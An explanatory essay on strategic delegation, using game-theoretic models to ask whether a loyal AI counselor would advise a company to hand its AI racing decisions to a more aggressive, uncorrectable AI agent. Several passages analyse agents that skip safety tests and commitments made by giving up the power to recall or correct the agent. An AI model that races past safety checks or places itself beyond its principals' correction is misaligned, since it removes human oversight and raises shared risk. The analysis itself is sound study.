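# Would a Loyal Counselor Recommend Handing Control to a More Aggressive Agent?

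## The counselor's question and the ideas needed to answer it

Strategic delegation means choosing a delegate with different goals from one's own in order to change how rivals behave. Economists have studied it since the 1980s, mostly in firms that hire managers, and writers on bargaining and war noticed it earlier. The delegate can now be an AI agent. Suppose two companies, Ash and Birch, are building competing AI systems. The head of each company decides how much computing power to buy, when to stop for safety tests and when to release. Each head could hand those decisions to an AI agent that buys more, stops less often and releases sooner than the head would. Each also has an adviser who never lies and wants only that head's company to do well. Both heads ask their advisers whether to let the agent run the program.

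Ash is a principal, meaning the person, firm or state whose interests are at stake and who may hand a decision to someone else. The AI agent would be Ash's delegate, a term that also covers a manager or negotiator who acts for the principal. It would be an aggressive delegate because its instructions or goals make it compete harder than Ash would in the same position. The adviser is a loyal counselor, meaning it says only what it believes and ranks options solely by its principal's interests.

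### Loyal to whom?

Real AI advisers have more complicated obligations. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, gives Claude three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the businesses that build on the model, and the users who talk to it. Claude should trust them in roughly that order, from most to least. When Claude negotiates for someone, Anthropic wants it to be honest and considerate toward the other party "without representing their interests". The other party's negotiator may be another instance of Claude, so Ash and Birch could consult the same model, with each copy working for only one company. But Anthropic also asks Claude to care about the wellbeing of people who are not its principals, while a loyal counselor counts Birch's losses only if Ash minds them.

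Two companies can therefore do badly as a pair even if each has a loyal adviser. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured something close to this. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64% of the value of the best possible plan. When each researcher had a separate Opus 5 agent, and the agents could message one another, together they achieved 30%.

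That result is weaker evidence about rivalry than it looks. Much of the shortfall coincided with inaction and waste, since fewer agents did anything in larger teams, and teams spent budget on jobs that never finished. In another setting, where agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic, better instructions raised the separate Opus 5 agents' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. A group with separate loyalties can still succeed if all its members could gain from a compromise. Ash and Birch are in a harder position because nobody has authority over both companies to give such instructions.

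### Schelling on choosing a delegate unlike oneself

Following most advice about delegation, Ash would reject the agent. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, summarizes the standard economic view that delegating is efficient only when the delegate's preferences are close enough to the principal's. This theory also assumes that the organization can always revise the limits it has set.

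The economist Thomas Schelling (1980; first published 1960) departed from both points in *The Strategy of Conflict*. In a short passage on delegation, he describes handing a decision to someone with different incentives as a move in the game, like a threat or a promise. His examples are thugs who collect extortion money, sadists who guard prisoners, and a military commander "of known motivation". Each makes it believable that a response will be carried out, even if the principal might have been unwilling to do it. Schelling concludes that "it may also be rational for a player to select irrational partners or agents".

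Schelling's numerical example shows that the delegate need not be irrational. In it, two players, Row and Column, each have two options. Column moves first and Row responds. A third person, the possible delegate, also has a stake in the result.

| | Column picks I | Column picks II |
|---|---|---|
| Row's side picks i | Row 5, Column 3, delegate 2 | Row 0, Column 2, delegate 1 |
| Row's side picks ii | Row 0, Column 4, delegate 1 | Row 1, Column 5, delegate 0 |

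If Row keeps the decision, Row will answer I with i and II with ii, since those replies give Row the most. Column can work this out, so Column picks II and gets 5, while Row gets 1. If Row instead hands the decision permanently to the delegate, who does better with i whatever Column has done, Column would get 3 from I and 2 from II. Column therefore picks I, and Row gets 5. Even if the delegate's 2 had to come out of Row's 5, Row would have 3 left, compared with 1 without the delegate.

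Once Column has picked I, the delegate does what Row would have done. Its value to Row comes from what it would have done had Column picked II, which never happens. (In contests where both sides move at once, the delegate has to act more aggressively than its principal would.) A counselor who recommends such a delegate therefore relies partly on behavior that nobody may ever observe.

Row has made a commitment, which is a choice made in advance that cannot easily be undone and that rivals take into account. Schelling (1956) had already analyzed such commitments in *An Essay on Bargaining*, which became a chapter of the book. A buyer's board might authorize its agent to pay up to $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to the buyer, and then be unable to meet again for months. If the seller knows this, the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale. The agent's strength comes from instructions that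 nobody can change in time. An insurance company is a different sort of delegate, because its strength comes from having interests of its own. It can threaten to sue more convincingly than the driver it insures because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents.

Schelling says in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea in graduate school from reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, not the book itself. He then saw it repeatedly in practice during five years around foreign-aid and military negotiations. In *The Art of Commitment*, he found the same logic in proposals to let theater commanders decide on the use of nuclear weapons, which came up in the 1964 presidential campaign. Part of the motive was to replace civilian hesitation with military boldness.

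An intent-aligned AI, which tries to do what its principal wants, does not fit this scheme well. Suppose Ash appoints one and tells it to race. Birch refuses to give way, the race turns costly, and Ash now wants to slow down. An agent that follows Ash's current wishes will slow down too. This responsiveness makes the agent safe to appoint, but if Birch can foresee it, the appointment gives Birch little reason to yield. To get Schelling's advantage from such an agent, Ash would have to visibly give up its own power to change the instructions.

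### The delegation game

Economists usually describe the situation as a two-stage game. In the incentive stage, the principals choose their delegates or set the delegates' goals. In the competition stage, the delegates, knowing those choices, play against each other. In a simple version from Ritz (2005), *Strategic incentives for market share*, the owners of two firms want profit but may pay their managers for market share as well as profit. The managers then choose how much to produce to maximize their own pay. Economists solve the game backwards, first working out how any given pair of managers would compete and then which managers the owners would want.

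A few terms do most of the work, and an invented pair of carmakers can illustrate them.

- A best reply is the action that serves a player best, given what the other does. If the rival builds 80,000 cars a month, a firm might earn most by building 50,000.
- A reaction function is the rule giving a player's best action for each action of the rival: say 40,000 cars against 100,000, 50,000 against 80,000, and 60,000 against 60,000.
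- A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which every player is already making a best reply. If both firms have that reaction function, both build 60,000.
- Actions are strategic substitutes when the best reply to a rival doing more is to do less, as with these production figures.
- Actions are strategic complements when the best reply to a rival doing more is to do more. Discounts often work this way: if the rival knocks $3,000 off a car, a firm that had planned to offer $1,000 may do best to offer $2,000. Cooper and John (1988) put it in terms of one player's increase raising the other's optimal strategy.

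The difference between substitutes and complements matters a lot to Ash. A manager who insists on building too many cars can push the rival into building fewer (substitutes), but one who insists on discounting draws bigger discounts in return (complements). It is not obvious which pattern fits AI development. If Ash's agent pulls ahead, Birch might abandon a product line or skip its own safety tests to keep up.

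When both principals can choose delegates, the natural outcome is an incentive equilibrium, in which neither principal wants to change its delegate's incentives given those the other has set. The term comes from Fershtman and Judd's 1987 model of managers' pay. Ritz explains that firms competing in strategic substitutes reach such an equilibrium by making their managers aggressive, which puts them in a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm does what is best for itself, but both end up with less than if neither had made its manager aggressive.

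Some firms do write contracts like this. Ritz examined the 2004 shareholder filings of General Motors and Ford and found that both based executives' bonuses partly on market share. At General Motors, management had recommended "very aggressive performance targets". By June 2005 the company's discounts averaged $7,032 a vehicle. Ritz calls the evidence suggestive but selective, which seems right. Market share is also easy to measure, and a board might reward it for that reason without considering how Toyota would respond.

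### Three questions in one

When the head of Ash asks whether to appoint the agent, the counselor could be answering any of three questions. Some made-up payoffs show how far the answers can differ.

| | Birch keeps control | Birch delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Ash keeps control | Ash 10, Birch 10 | Ash 6, Birch 12 |
| Ash delegates | Ash 12, Birch 6 | Ash 8, Birch 8 |

Suppose the counselor asks what is best for Ash if Birch does not change its delegate. Ash gets 12 by delegating and 10 by not delegating, so the counselor recommends delegating. If Birch has already appointed an aggressive agent, Ash gets 8 by delegating and 6 by not delegating, so the advice is the same.

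To work out what is best for Ash if Birch gets the same advice, the counselor has to forecast what happens once both companies have it. If both follow it, each gets 8, so Ash loses 2 instead of gaining the 2 it hoped for. That alone does not make it wise for Ash to hold back while Birch goes ahead, since Ash would then get 6. But it does mean that nobody should present the 12 to Ash as the likely result.

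Given these numbers, Ash should want an agreement under which both companies keep control and each gets 10. Ash would prefer a deal that bound only Birch, but Birch has no reason to sign it.

A counselor can truthfully and loyally answer "delegate" to a head who asks about a fixed rival and "try to get a mutual ban" to a head who asks about agreements. But saying only "delegate," without specifying which question it answers, is dangerous because the head will probably picture the 12.

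Shared advice can also go wrong without a prisoner's dilemma. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had groups of 50 GPT agents choose between roads. When one added sentence warned that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the alternative nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, the group suffers even though each player makes a best reply. These agents failed to make best replies because they had all formed the same wrong forecast of one another. Two other model families shifted the same way but did not converge on one road, so the size of the effect depends on the model. Still, if Ash and Birch consult copies of one system, their counselors may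 share mistakes as well as sound reasoning.

### The checks, in order

A loyal counselor has several things to check before recommending an aggressive delegate. Checking them in order saves work, because a bad enough answer early on can rule out the delegate without the remaining checks.

1. How much would the principal gain if the rival kept its present delegate, and how aggressive would the delegate have to be? If there is no gain even here, the counselor can stop.
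2. Will the rival back off or push back? The gain usually rests on the rival doing less, and with strategic complements it may do more.
3. Can the rival see the commitment, and will it last? Schelling points out that a buyer who has bet a third party not to pay above $16,000 is exposed if the seller can pay that third party to cancel the bet.
4. What happens if the rival's counselor recommends the same thing?
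5. Could the two delegates reach deadlock? If the buyer has bound itself to $16,000 and the seller, in a letter already in the mail, to $19,000, there is no sale, though both wanted one.
6. What is the control loss, meaning the share of its payoff that the principal should expect to lose because it can no longer correct or recall the delegate? In the table above, a control loss of one fifth turns the 12 into 9.6, which is less than the 10 Ash gets if both companies keep control. Researchers dispute whether honest AI advisers would keep people from giving up too much control, so the counselor has to put this cost in front of the principal explicitly.
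7. Do people and AI agents behave as the models assume?
8. Would something else serve the principal better, such as a delegate that races only if the rival's does, or a limit that binds both sides?

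## Working out how aggressive a delegate to recommend

Before recommending an aggressive delegate, a counselor has to know how much the principal could gain and how aggressive the delegate should be. Economists worked this out for competing firms in the 1980s, and the calculation is short enough to do by hand. It assumes for now that the rival keeps its current delegate.

### How a pay contract changes the manager's behavior

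Two firms make the same product. Firm 1 makes q1 units and firm 2 makes q2. They choose at the same time, and everything sells at the price

p = a − b(q1 + q2).

Here a is the price at which sales fall to zero, and b is how fast the price falls as the firms make more. Each unit costs c to make, so firm i's profit is (p − c)qi and its sales revenue is p·qi. Economists call this setup Cournot competition.

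Each owner wants profit, but hires a manager to choose the output and pays the manager according to

αi × profit + (1 − αi) × sales revenue.

If α is 1, the manager cares only about profit. If α is 0, the manager cares only about revenue. Since costs reduce profit but not revenue, only the fraction α of the cost affects the manager's pay:

αi(p − c)qi + (1 − αi)p·qi = (p − αi·c)qi.

The right-hand side is the profit of a firm whose unit cost is αi·c. A manager with an α of 3/4 therefore acts like an ordinary profit-maximizer who believes that a car that costs $20,000 to build costs only $15,000. The manager doesn't need to enjoy a fight or dislike the rival.

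Making one more unit brings in the price p, but it also lowers the price of the firm's other units, which costs the firm b·qi. The manager expands until what remains just covers the cost the manager perceives, so that a − 2b·qi − b·qj = αi·c. Rearranging gives the manager's reaction function:

qi = (a − αi·c − b·qj) / 2b.

If the rival makes one unit more, the manager makes half a unit less, so outputs are strategic substitutes. A lower α raises the manager's output by the same amount whatever the rival does, which shifts the whole reaction function outward. The rival's reaction function stays where it was, but the rival now faces a larger output and replies with a smaller one. Solving the two reaction functions together gives

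qi = (a − 2αi·c + αj·c) / 3b.

For every two units that a lower α1 adds to firm 1's output, firm 2 makes one unit less.

### The gain when only one owner does this

Let a = b = 1 and c = 1/2. If both managers maximize profit, each firm produces 1/6, the price is 2/3, and each owner earns 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. Now suppose owner 1 sets α at 3/4 and owner 2 changes nothing. Firm 1 produces 1/4, firm 2 produces 1/8, and the price falls to 5/8. Owner 1 earns 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, and owner 2 earns 1/64.

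Owner 1's profit has risen by one eighth, as it would for any a, b and c in this model as long as the owner picks the best α. If Ash and Birch each started with 10, Ash would end up with 11.25 and Birch with about 5.6. Birch's loss is three and a half times Ash's gain, and the counselor can use this to judge how badly Birch will want to respond.

Owner 1 gains only because firm 2 cuts its output. If firm 2 kept making 1/6, firm 1's manager would make 11/48 and owner 1 would earn about 0.024, less than the 0.028 (1/36) it earned before. To break even, owner 1 needs firm 2 to cut its output by a little more than half as much as the model predicts.

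The table shows what happens at other values of α.

| α set by owner 1 | Firm 1 makes | Firm 2 makes | Owner 1 earns | Owner 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.0278 | 0.0278 |
| 7/8 | 0.208 | 0.146 | 0.0304 | 0.0213 |
| 3/4 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.0313 | 0.0156 |
| 1/2 | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.0278 | 0.0069 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best α is (5c − a)/4c, which is 3/4 here. Lowering α only half as far, to 7/8, gets owner 1 three quarters of the gain. Lowering it twice as far, to 1/2, leaves owner 1 with the same profit it had at the start, although the rival is much worse off. A manager who cares only about revenue drives the rival out and earns the owner nothing. An unsure counselor should therefore err toward a milder delegate, because undershooting loses the principal no more than overshooting by the same amount, and overshooting far enough leaves the principal worse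 off than having no delegate.

A delegate that has a say in its own goals can easily end up too aggressive. In *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, Fanti, Gori and Sodini model an owner and a manager who bargain over the manager's bonus for sales. The manager wants a bigger bonus than is good for the owner. When two competing firms sell identical products and only one has such a manager, its owner no longer gains from delegating once the manager has a third of the bargaining power.

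### Why it is as good as moving first

The profit of 1/32 also appears in an older model, in which one firm (the Stackelberg leader, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg) chooses its output first and the other firm sees this and responds. The leader knows that if it produces q1, the follower will produce half of what is left of the market, (1/2 − q1)/2. The leader can therefore choose any point on the follower's reaction function, and its most profitable choice is to produce 1/4, which leads the follower to produce 1/8.

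An owner who hires a manager can reach the same point even though both firms choose their outputs simultaneously. Huck, Müller and Normann (2000) explain in *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* that the owner can shift the manager's reaction function to cross the rival's at any point the owner chooses.

Owner 1 couldn't get this result by announcing that it will make 1/4. If firm 2 believed the announcement and made 1/8, owner 1 would earn the most, about 0.035, by making 3/16 instead. Firm 2 can work this out, so it would not believe the announcement. The manager really does want to make 1/4 when firm 2 makes 1/8, because the manager sees a lower cost. An intent-aligned AI would be no more believable than the announcement, because it would ease off as soon as Ash wanted it to.

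Scrimitore (2010), in *Managerial Incentives and Stackelberg Equilibria in Oligopoly*, found that the match with the Stackelberg leader holds for any number of profit-maximizing rivals, but only if a single firm delegates. With two such rivals instead of one, delegating would raise the owner's profit in the example from 1/64 to 1/48, a gain of a third. More rivals thus make a lone aggressive delegate more attractive, but also make it less likely that the delegate will be the only one.

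A firm can sometimes plausibly be the only one to delegate. Scrimitore describes a 1995 model by the economist Kaushik Basu in which hiring a manager is expensive, so sometimes only the more efficient firm hires one, and it becomes the leader.

### Who worked this out, and with which contracts

Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, started from Schelling's passage about thugs and military commanders and concluded that, in markets where firms affect one another, firms that try to maximize profit don't necessarily earn the most. In Vickers's opening example, a firm is deciding whether to enter a monopolist's market. Entry is profitable only if the incumbent doesn't fight. Once the newcomer has entered, the incumbent earns more by sharing the market than by fighting, so the newcomer enters if the incumbent's managers care only about profit. If the managers would fight,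 the newcomer stays out, and the incumbent earns more than it would by sharing. Vickers also showed that when only one firm delegates, it does as well as a Stackelberg leader.

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, asked what happens when every owner chooses incentives with the others in mind, and they added uncertainty about costs. They had circulated a version in 1984, so the idea reached print from two directions at about the same time. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, used essentially the same model and put the result in terms of how competitive a market becomes. When firms compete by choosing quantities, delegation moves them toward perfect competition, where profits vanish. (When they compete on price, it moves them the other way.)

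The contracts differ in what the owner adds to profit. Fershtman and Judd and Sklivas add revenue, as in the derivation above. Vickers adds the number of units sold, so that the manager maximizes profit plus a fixed bonus per unit. If everyone knows the cost, the difference is only one of notation, because

(p − αc)q = (p − c)q + (1 − α)c·q.

An α of 3/4 with a cost of 1/2 is the same as a bonus of 1/8 per unit. But putting weight on revenue has less effect when costs are low. If making another unit costs nothing, profit and revenue are the same, so α has no effect. Huck and colleagues set costs at zero in their experiment, so they used a bonus per unit.

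All these contracts are linear, meaning they add profit and size with fixed weights. Ritz combined profit and market share in the same way for convenience, while noting some support for it in surveys of executive pay. Linearity also keeps the problem manageable. If both owners could write any contract, one might order its manager to flood the market unless the rival stuck to a particular output, and many divisions of the market could then be equilibria. When costs are known and only one owner delegates, that owner loses nothing by using a linear contract, because no contract can achieve a better outcome for it than the best point on the rival's reaction function.

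### When nobody knows the costs yet

Fershtman and Judd found that uncertainty about costs brings owners closer to plain profit maximization. If the two firms' costs tend to rise and fall together, owners move further from it.

The case of a lone delegating owner shows why. Suppose the owner signs the contract before anyone knows the costs, and both managers learn them before choosing how much to make. The revenue contract amounts to a bonus of (1 − α)c per unit, so it pushes the manager hardest when costs are high, which is when the firm should make less. The owner therefore wants a weaker push. If firm 1's cost is equally likely to be 3/8 or 5/8, while firm 2's is certain to be 1/2, the best α rises from 0.75 to about 0.79. If firm 2 instead has the same cost as firm 1, a high cost for firm 1 also means a weaker rival, so the owner gains more from pushing the manager and the best α falls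 back to about 0.78.

Under Vickers's contract, by contrast, the best bonus per unit is 1/8 in all these cases, because a fixed bonus doesn't grow when costs do. Two instructions that look equivalent when the owner writes them can therefore lead to different behavior if costs turn out higher than expected. Uncertainty about costs is not always a reason to choose a milder delegate, but the counselor should work out what the delegate's instructions would make it do if costs are high.

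### From output to racing speed

To apply this to Ash and Birch, replace output with speed: how quickly each company trains and releases new systems. Call the speeds sA and sB. Ash's payoff is then

(a − b(sA + sB) − c) × sA,

and Birch's has the same form. The number a is what a unit of speed would be worth if there were no danger, and c is what it costs in computing power and staff. In the market, b measured how fast the price fell. Here it measures how fast speed loses value as the two companies together increase a shared risk, such as an accident that turns customers away from both of them or brings in harsh regulation.

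With the same numbers as before, an aggressive delegate raises Ash's speed by half, from 1/6 to 1/4, and Birch slows by a quarter, from 1/6 to 1/8. Ash's payoff rises by an eighth, as does total speed, from 1/3 to 3/8. If risk is proportional to total speed, it also rises by an eighth.

When firms overproduce, customers pay less, and Scrimitore finds that in quantity competition society as a whole gains as more firms appoint aggressive managers. But when racing makes speed less valuable by making accidents more likely, no one else gains what the racers lose. Users may like getting new systems sooner, but that benefit would have to be large enough to make up for the added danger.

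Ash could get its AI agent to choose a speed of 1/4 in at least three ways. It could tell the agent to ignore a quarter of the cost of computing and staff, to value each unit of speed at 1/8 more than it is worth, or to care only about beating Birch. *On the collusive nature of managerial contracts based on comparative performance* (Delbono and Lambertini, 2020) shows that when the products are identical, a lone delegating owner does best with a manager who maximizes the firm's own profit minus the rival's.

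These agents all earn Ash the same amount if Birch backs off, but they behave differently if it doesn't. The agent that wants only to beat Birch goes at 1/4 whatever Birch does. That can be an advantage because, as Ritz points out, a good contract also makes a manager harder for rivals to manipulate. But if Birch speeds up to 1/4 as well, this agent stays at 1/4 and both companies earn nothing. The agent that ignores a quarter of its costs would instead slow to 3/16, and Ash would still earn about 0.012. A counselor who isn't sure how Birch will react should prefer the second kind of agent.

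The translation from output to speed borrows several assumptions that are more doubtful for AI companies than for carmakers.

- **There is no prize for finishing first.** Each company's payoff grows with its own speed, and the slower company still gets its share. A race in which the winner takes nearly everything would need a different formula.
- **A company that goes slowly bears little of the risk.** In the formula, the shared risk lowers the value of each unit of speed, so a company that stops altogether loses nothing in an accident. Suppose instead that an accident would hurt both companies equally, and that every unit of speed adds the same amount of expected harm. Birch's next unit of speed would then be just as dangerous for Birch whether Ash was racing or not. Birch would have no reason to slow down, and Ash would gain nothing from its delegate.
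- **Each company's speed hurts the other as much as it hurts itself.** The gain shrinks quickly if this is not so. By Delbono and Lambertini's formulas for firms with differing products, an owner whose output lowers the rival's price only half as much as its own gains less than half of one percent from being the only one to delegate, compared with 12.5% when the products are identical.
- **Birch knows what Ash's agent will do, and Ash cannot change it later.** Otherwise Birch has no reason to reply to the agent instead of to Ash.
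- **The counselor knows the numbers.** A carmaker can estimate from past sales how much a price will fall. Nobody has comparable data on the value of racing. If the counselor believes that a is 1 when it is really 3/4, it will recommend an α of 3/4, and Ash will gain exactly nothing. If the true value is lower still, the delegate makes Ash worse off. People who are excited about a technology are likely to make this particular mistake.

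The most important assumption is that Birch slows down when Ash speeds up. The formula guarantees this, because every unit of speed that Ash adds makes Birch's next unit worth less. Real rivals may not slow down, even in a simple market. In the experiment by Huck and colleagues, students played the managers of two competing firms, and theory predicted that a manager would cut output from 20 units to 16 if only the rival manager had a sales bonus. Managers in that position instead averaged between 20.6 and 23 units across the three versions of the experiment, and the owners who had offered the bonus would have done better without it.

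## Checking whether the rival will back off or push back

In the output market, the rival always backs off. This isn't true of other kinds of competition, and in some of them Ash would benefit from a delegate that competes less hard than Ash would.

### The sign rule

Suppose Ash is already doing what is best for it, given what Birch does. A small change in Ash's own action then has almost no direct effect on its payoff, just as a step near the top of a hill hardly changes one's height. What remains is the effect through Birch:

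gain to me ≈ (effect of the rival's action on me) × (how the rival's action responds to mine) × (size of the tilt).

The size of the tilt is the change in my action that the delegate brings about. In the output example, each firm produced 1/6, so an extra unit from the rival cost firm 1 about 1/6, and the rival produced half a unit less for each unit that firm 1 added. The rule therefore predicts a gain of (−1/6) × (−1/2) = 1/12 per unit of tilt. If the delegate adds 0.01 to output, the predicted gain is 0.00083 and the exact gain is 0.00078. The rule overstates the gain by more for larger tilts, because the delegate's overshooting starts to cost money. At the best tilt, the true gain is half the predicted gain. A counselor should therefore use the rule to choose the direction of the tilt and the full calculation to choose its size.

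The first two factors can each be positive or negative, which gives four cases. Fudenberg and Tirole (1984) named the strategies in *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look*.

| If the rival does more, I am | If I do more, the rival does | Advice | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse off | Less | Do more | Top dog | Output of identical cars |
| Worse off | More | Do less | Puppy dog | Discounts |
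| Better off | More | Do more | Fat cat | Safety tests that customers come to expect from everyone |
| Better off | Less | Do less | Lean and hungry look | Safety research that both companies can use |

Only the top dog strategy requires an aggressive delegate. *The Fudenberg-Tirole Taxonomy*, a teaching page, summarizes it as a commitment to be tough "so our rivals will be SOFT". The last row may be uncomfortable for the counselor, because if Birch would do the shared safety research that Ash leaves undone, a counselor loyal only to Ash would recommend a delegate who visibly skimps on it.

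To fill in the second column, the counselor has to know how Ash's action changes the value of Birch's next step. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer define substitutes and complements this way in *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1983), a working paper they published in 1985. Aggressive play can reduce a rival's total profit and still make its next unit of effort more profitable. If customers stay only with companies whose newest model is close to the best, a lead for Ash would make Birch poorer but also make catching up more valuable, so Birch would speed up. Total profit matters more for a company deciding whether to enter, and Bulow and colleagues point out that earlier studies of entry looked only at total profit. Ash's delegate might therefore keep a third company out of the race while provoking Birch, which is already in it.

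### When firms compete on price

Suppose two firms make similar products at zero cost. At prices p1 and p2, firm 1 sells 1 − p1 + p2/2 units, and firm 2's demand has the same form. Firm 1's most profitable price is 1/2 + p2/4, so if firm 2 raises its price by four cents, firm 1 raises its own by one. With undistorted managers, who want only profit, each firm charges 2/3 and earns 0.444.

Firm 1 benefits when the rival charges more, and the rival raises its price when firm 1 does. Both factors are positive, so owner 1 should want a manager who charges more than the owner would. The owner can bring this about by deducting something from the manager's pay for each unit sold. The best deduction for an owner who acts alone is 5/56, or about 0.09. The table also shows what happens if owner 1 instead pays the same amount as a bonus.

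| Managers | Price 1 | Price 2 | Owner 1 earns | Owner 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's manager gets a bonus of 5/56 per unit | 0.619 | 0.655 | 0.438 | 0.429 |
| Both undistorted | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| Firm 1's manager loses 5/56 per unit | 0.714 | 0.679 | 0.446 | 0.460 |
| Both managers lose 1/11 per unit | 0.727 | 0.727 | 0.463 | 0.463 |

The aggressive manager in the first row beats the rival but makes its owner worse off. The owner is better off with the softer manager in the third row, despite losing to the rival. Scrimitore describes the rival's win as an advantage of not delegating, since a firm that does not delegate can undercut one that does. A loyal counselor would recommend the softer manager, even though a counselor who wanted Ash to beat Birch would reject it. Since the gain is only half a percent, the loyal counselor might reasonably make no recommendation.

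Most of the benefit comes when both owners choose softer managers. Each firm then charges 8/11 and earns 4% more than with undistorted managers, so here it helps Ash if Birch gets the same advice. Customers pay higher prices as a result. If the two firms fixed prices together, they would charge 1 and earn 0.5 each, and softer managers give them about a third of that increase in profit. Delbono and Lambertini think antitrust authorities should look at pay contracts that have this effect, and a counselor should warn its principal about that.

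All this assumes customers choose between the two products. If they buy both together, like a chip and the software that runs on it, a higher price for one hurts the seller of the other. Fanti and colleagues note that in that case, delegation leaves both firms worse off if they compete on price and better off if they compete on quantity.

### Contracts that reward relative profit

It would be awkward if the advice depended on whether a firm "really" sets its price or its quantity, since most firms do some of each. Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, found a type of contract for which the outcome does not depend on it. Each owner tells its manager to maximize the firm's own profit plus some fraction of the rival's profit. The fraction can be negative, in which case the manager gains when the rival loses. For the demand used above,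 their formulas give these results:

| | Price with undistorted managers | Each owner earns | Fraction of rival's profit that owners choose | Price with those managers | Each owner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers set prices | 0.667 | 0.444 | +1/3 | 0.75 | 0.469 |
| Managers set quantities | 0.800 | 0.480 | −1/5 | 0.75 | 0.469 |

Owners make managers who set prices less aggressive and managers who set quantities more aggressive, and both pairs of owners reach the same outcome. Compared with where they started, the owners whose managers set prices are better off, and the owners whose managers set quantities are worse off.

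Miller and Pazgal also found that the right fraction for one firm depends on whether the other firm's manager sets price or quantity, not on which its own manager sets. Ash can take many of Birch's customers by undercutting it if Birch holds its price fixed, but fewer if Birch holds its quantity fixed, because Birch will then cut its own price until it has sold everything. The counselor should therefore ask which one Birch would hold fixed. A company that has already paid for its data centers will probably cut prices before it leaves them idle, so it is more like a firm that sets quantities.

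The equivalence holds only if owners have enough control over how their managers react. A contract that rewards sales moves the manager's whole reaction function up or down, while a contract on relative profit also changes its slope. That is why the softer managers in the price example, whose pay depends on sales, stop at 0.727 and not 0.75. Miller and Pazgal show that the problem of many equilibria returns if owners have still more control and can choose the slope and the height separately, because any outcome with positive prices and quantities can then be an equilibrium. The theory may therefore give no prediction to a counselor who can write any instructions for an AI agent.

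### Races for a prize

Companies that race to build a new technology may be competing for something that only one of them can have, such as a patent or a dominant position, and they do not get their money back if they lose. Economists call this a contest. In the standard version, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, a company's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If Ash puts in x1 and Birch x2, and the prize is worth 1 to each, Ash expects

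x1/(x1 + x2) − x1.

Now let Ash appoint a delegate who acts as if the prize were worth v. An aggressive delegate has a v above 1. It adds effort until v·x2/(x1 + x2)² = 1, and Birch, which has no such delegate, adds effort until x1/(x1 + x2)² = 1. Together these give x1 = v·x2, so the delegate wins with probability v/(1 + v) and spends v²/(1 + v)². Ash is left with

v/(1 + v) − v²/(1 + v)² = v/(1 + v)².

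| Delegate values the prize at | Ash's effort | Birch's effort | Ash's chance of winning | Ash expects | Birch expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.111 | 0.222 | 33% | 0.222 | 0.444 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.222 | 67% | 0.222 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 0.563 | 0.188 | 75% | 0.188 | 0.063 |

Ash does best with v = 1, a delegate who wants exactly what Ash wants. A more aggressive delegate wins more often and makes Birch back off, but not by enough to cover the extra expense. When the two companies are even, Birch's reaction function is flat, so the middle factor in the sign rule is zero.

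Possajennikov (2009), in *Commitment in symmetric contests*, proves that this holds for any size of commitment in any two-player contest of this kind where extra effort brings constant or diminishing returns. It can fail when effort brings increasing returns. Suppose that doubling one's effort quadruples one's odds. Two equal racers would then each spend 0.5 and expect no net gain. If Ash could bind a delegate to spend 0.51 whatever happened, Birch would expect a loss at any positive effort and would drop out, leaving Ash with 0.49. The advice can therefore depend more on how decisive a lead in effort is than on anything else about the race.

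The result also assumes that Birch keeps an undistorted delegate. If Ash visibly appoints a delegate with v = 2 before Birch has chosen, Birch does best with a soft delegate who values the prize at 2/3. Ash then expects 0.375 and Birch 0.125. Kräkel (2000), in *Delegation and Strategic Compensation in Tournaments*, found outcomes like this, in which one owner makes its manager aggressive and the other makes its manager soft, as well as one in which both managers maximize profit. Kräkel (2002), in *Delegation and strategic incentives for managers in contests*, found an advantage for the owner who chooses first. But appointing an aggressive delegate first is a gamble, because if Birch appoints one who is just as aggressive, each company spends 0.5 for an even chance of winning 1, and neither expects to gain anything.

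### Three or more racers

With a third equal company in the race, the incentive to appoint an aggressive delegate returns. If all three have undistorted delegates, each has an expected payoff of 1/9, or 0.111. If only Ash appoints a delegate who values the prize at v, Ash's expected payoff is (2v − 1)/(2v + 1)², which is highest at v = 3/2. At that value, Ash's chance of winning rises from a third to a half and each rival cuts its effort from 0.222 to 0.188. Ash's expected payoff is then 0.125, one eighth more than with an undistorted delegate, which is the same proportional gain as in the output market.

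The rivals back off because each makes only a third of the total effort. When a company makes less than half of the total, its next unit of effort is worth less if someone else does more. Dixit (1987) gives the general condition in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*: any one player gains by overcommitting if none of its rivals is more likely than not to win.

In *Strategic Delegation and Mergers in Oligopolistic Contests*, Kräkel and Sliwka (2002) study owners who use the familiar contracts on profit and sales. They find that the owners of two equal firms have their managers maximize profit alone. With three equal firms, each owner has its manager count only five sixths of the cost of effort, and each then expects 1/15 of the prize. In other outcomes, one manager cares only about sales and every other firm drops out. If the other managers count their costs in full, the winner gains nothing,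 because keeping them out requires spending as much as the whole prize is worth.

Counting companies is not enough to tell whether commitment helps, though. Possajennikov constructs a race in which each player competes against the average effort of the others, and players gain nothing from commitment, however many there are. A market might work this way if customers compare each product with a typical alternative.

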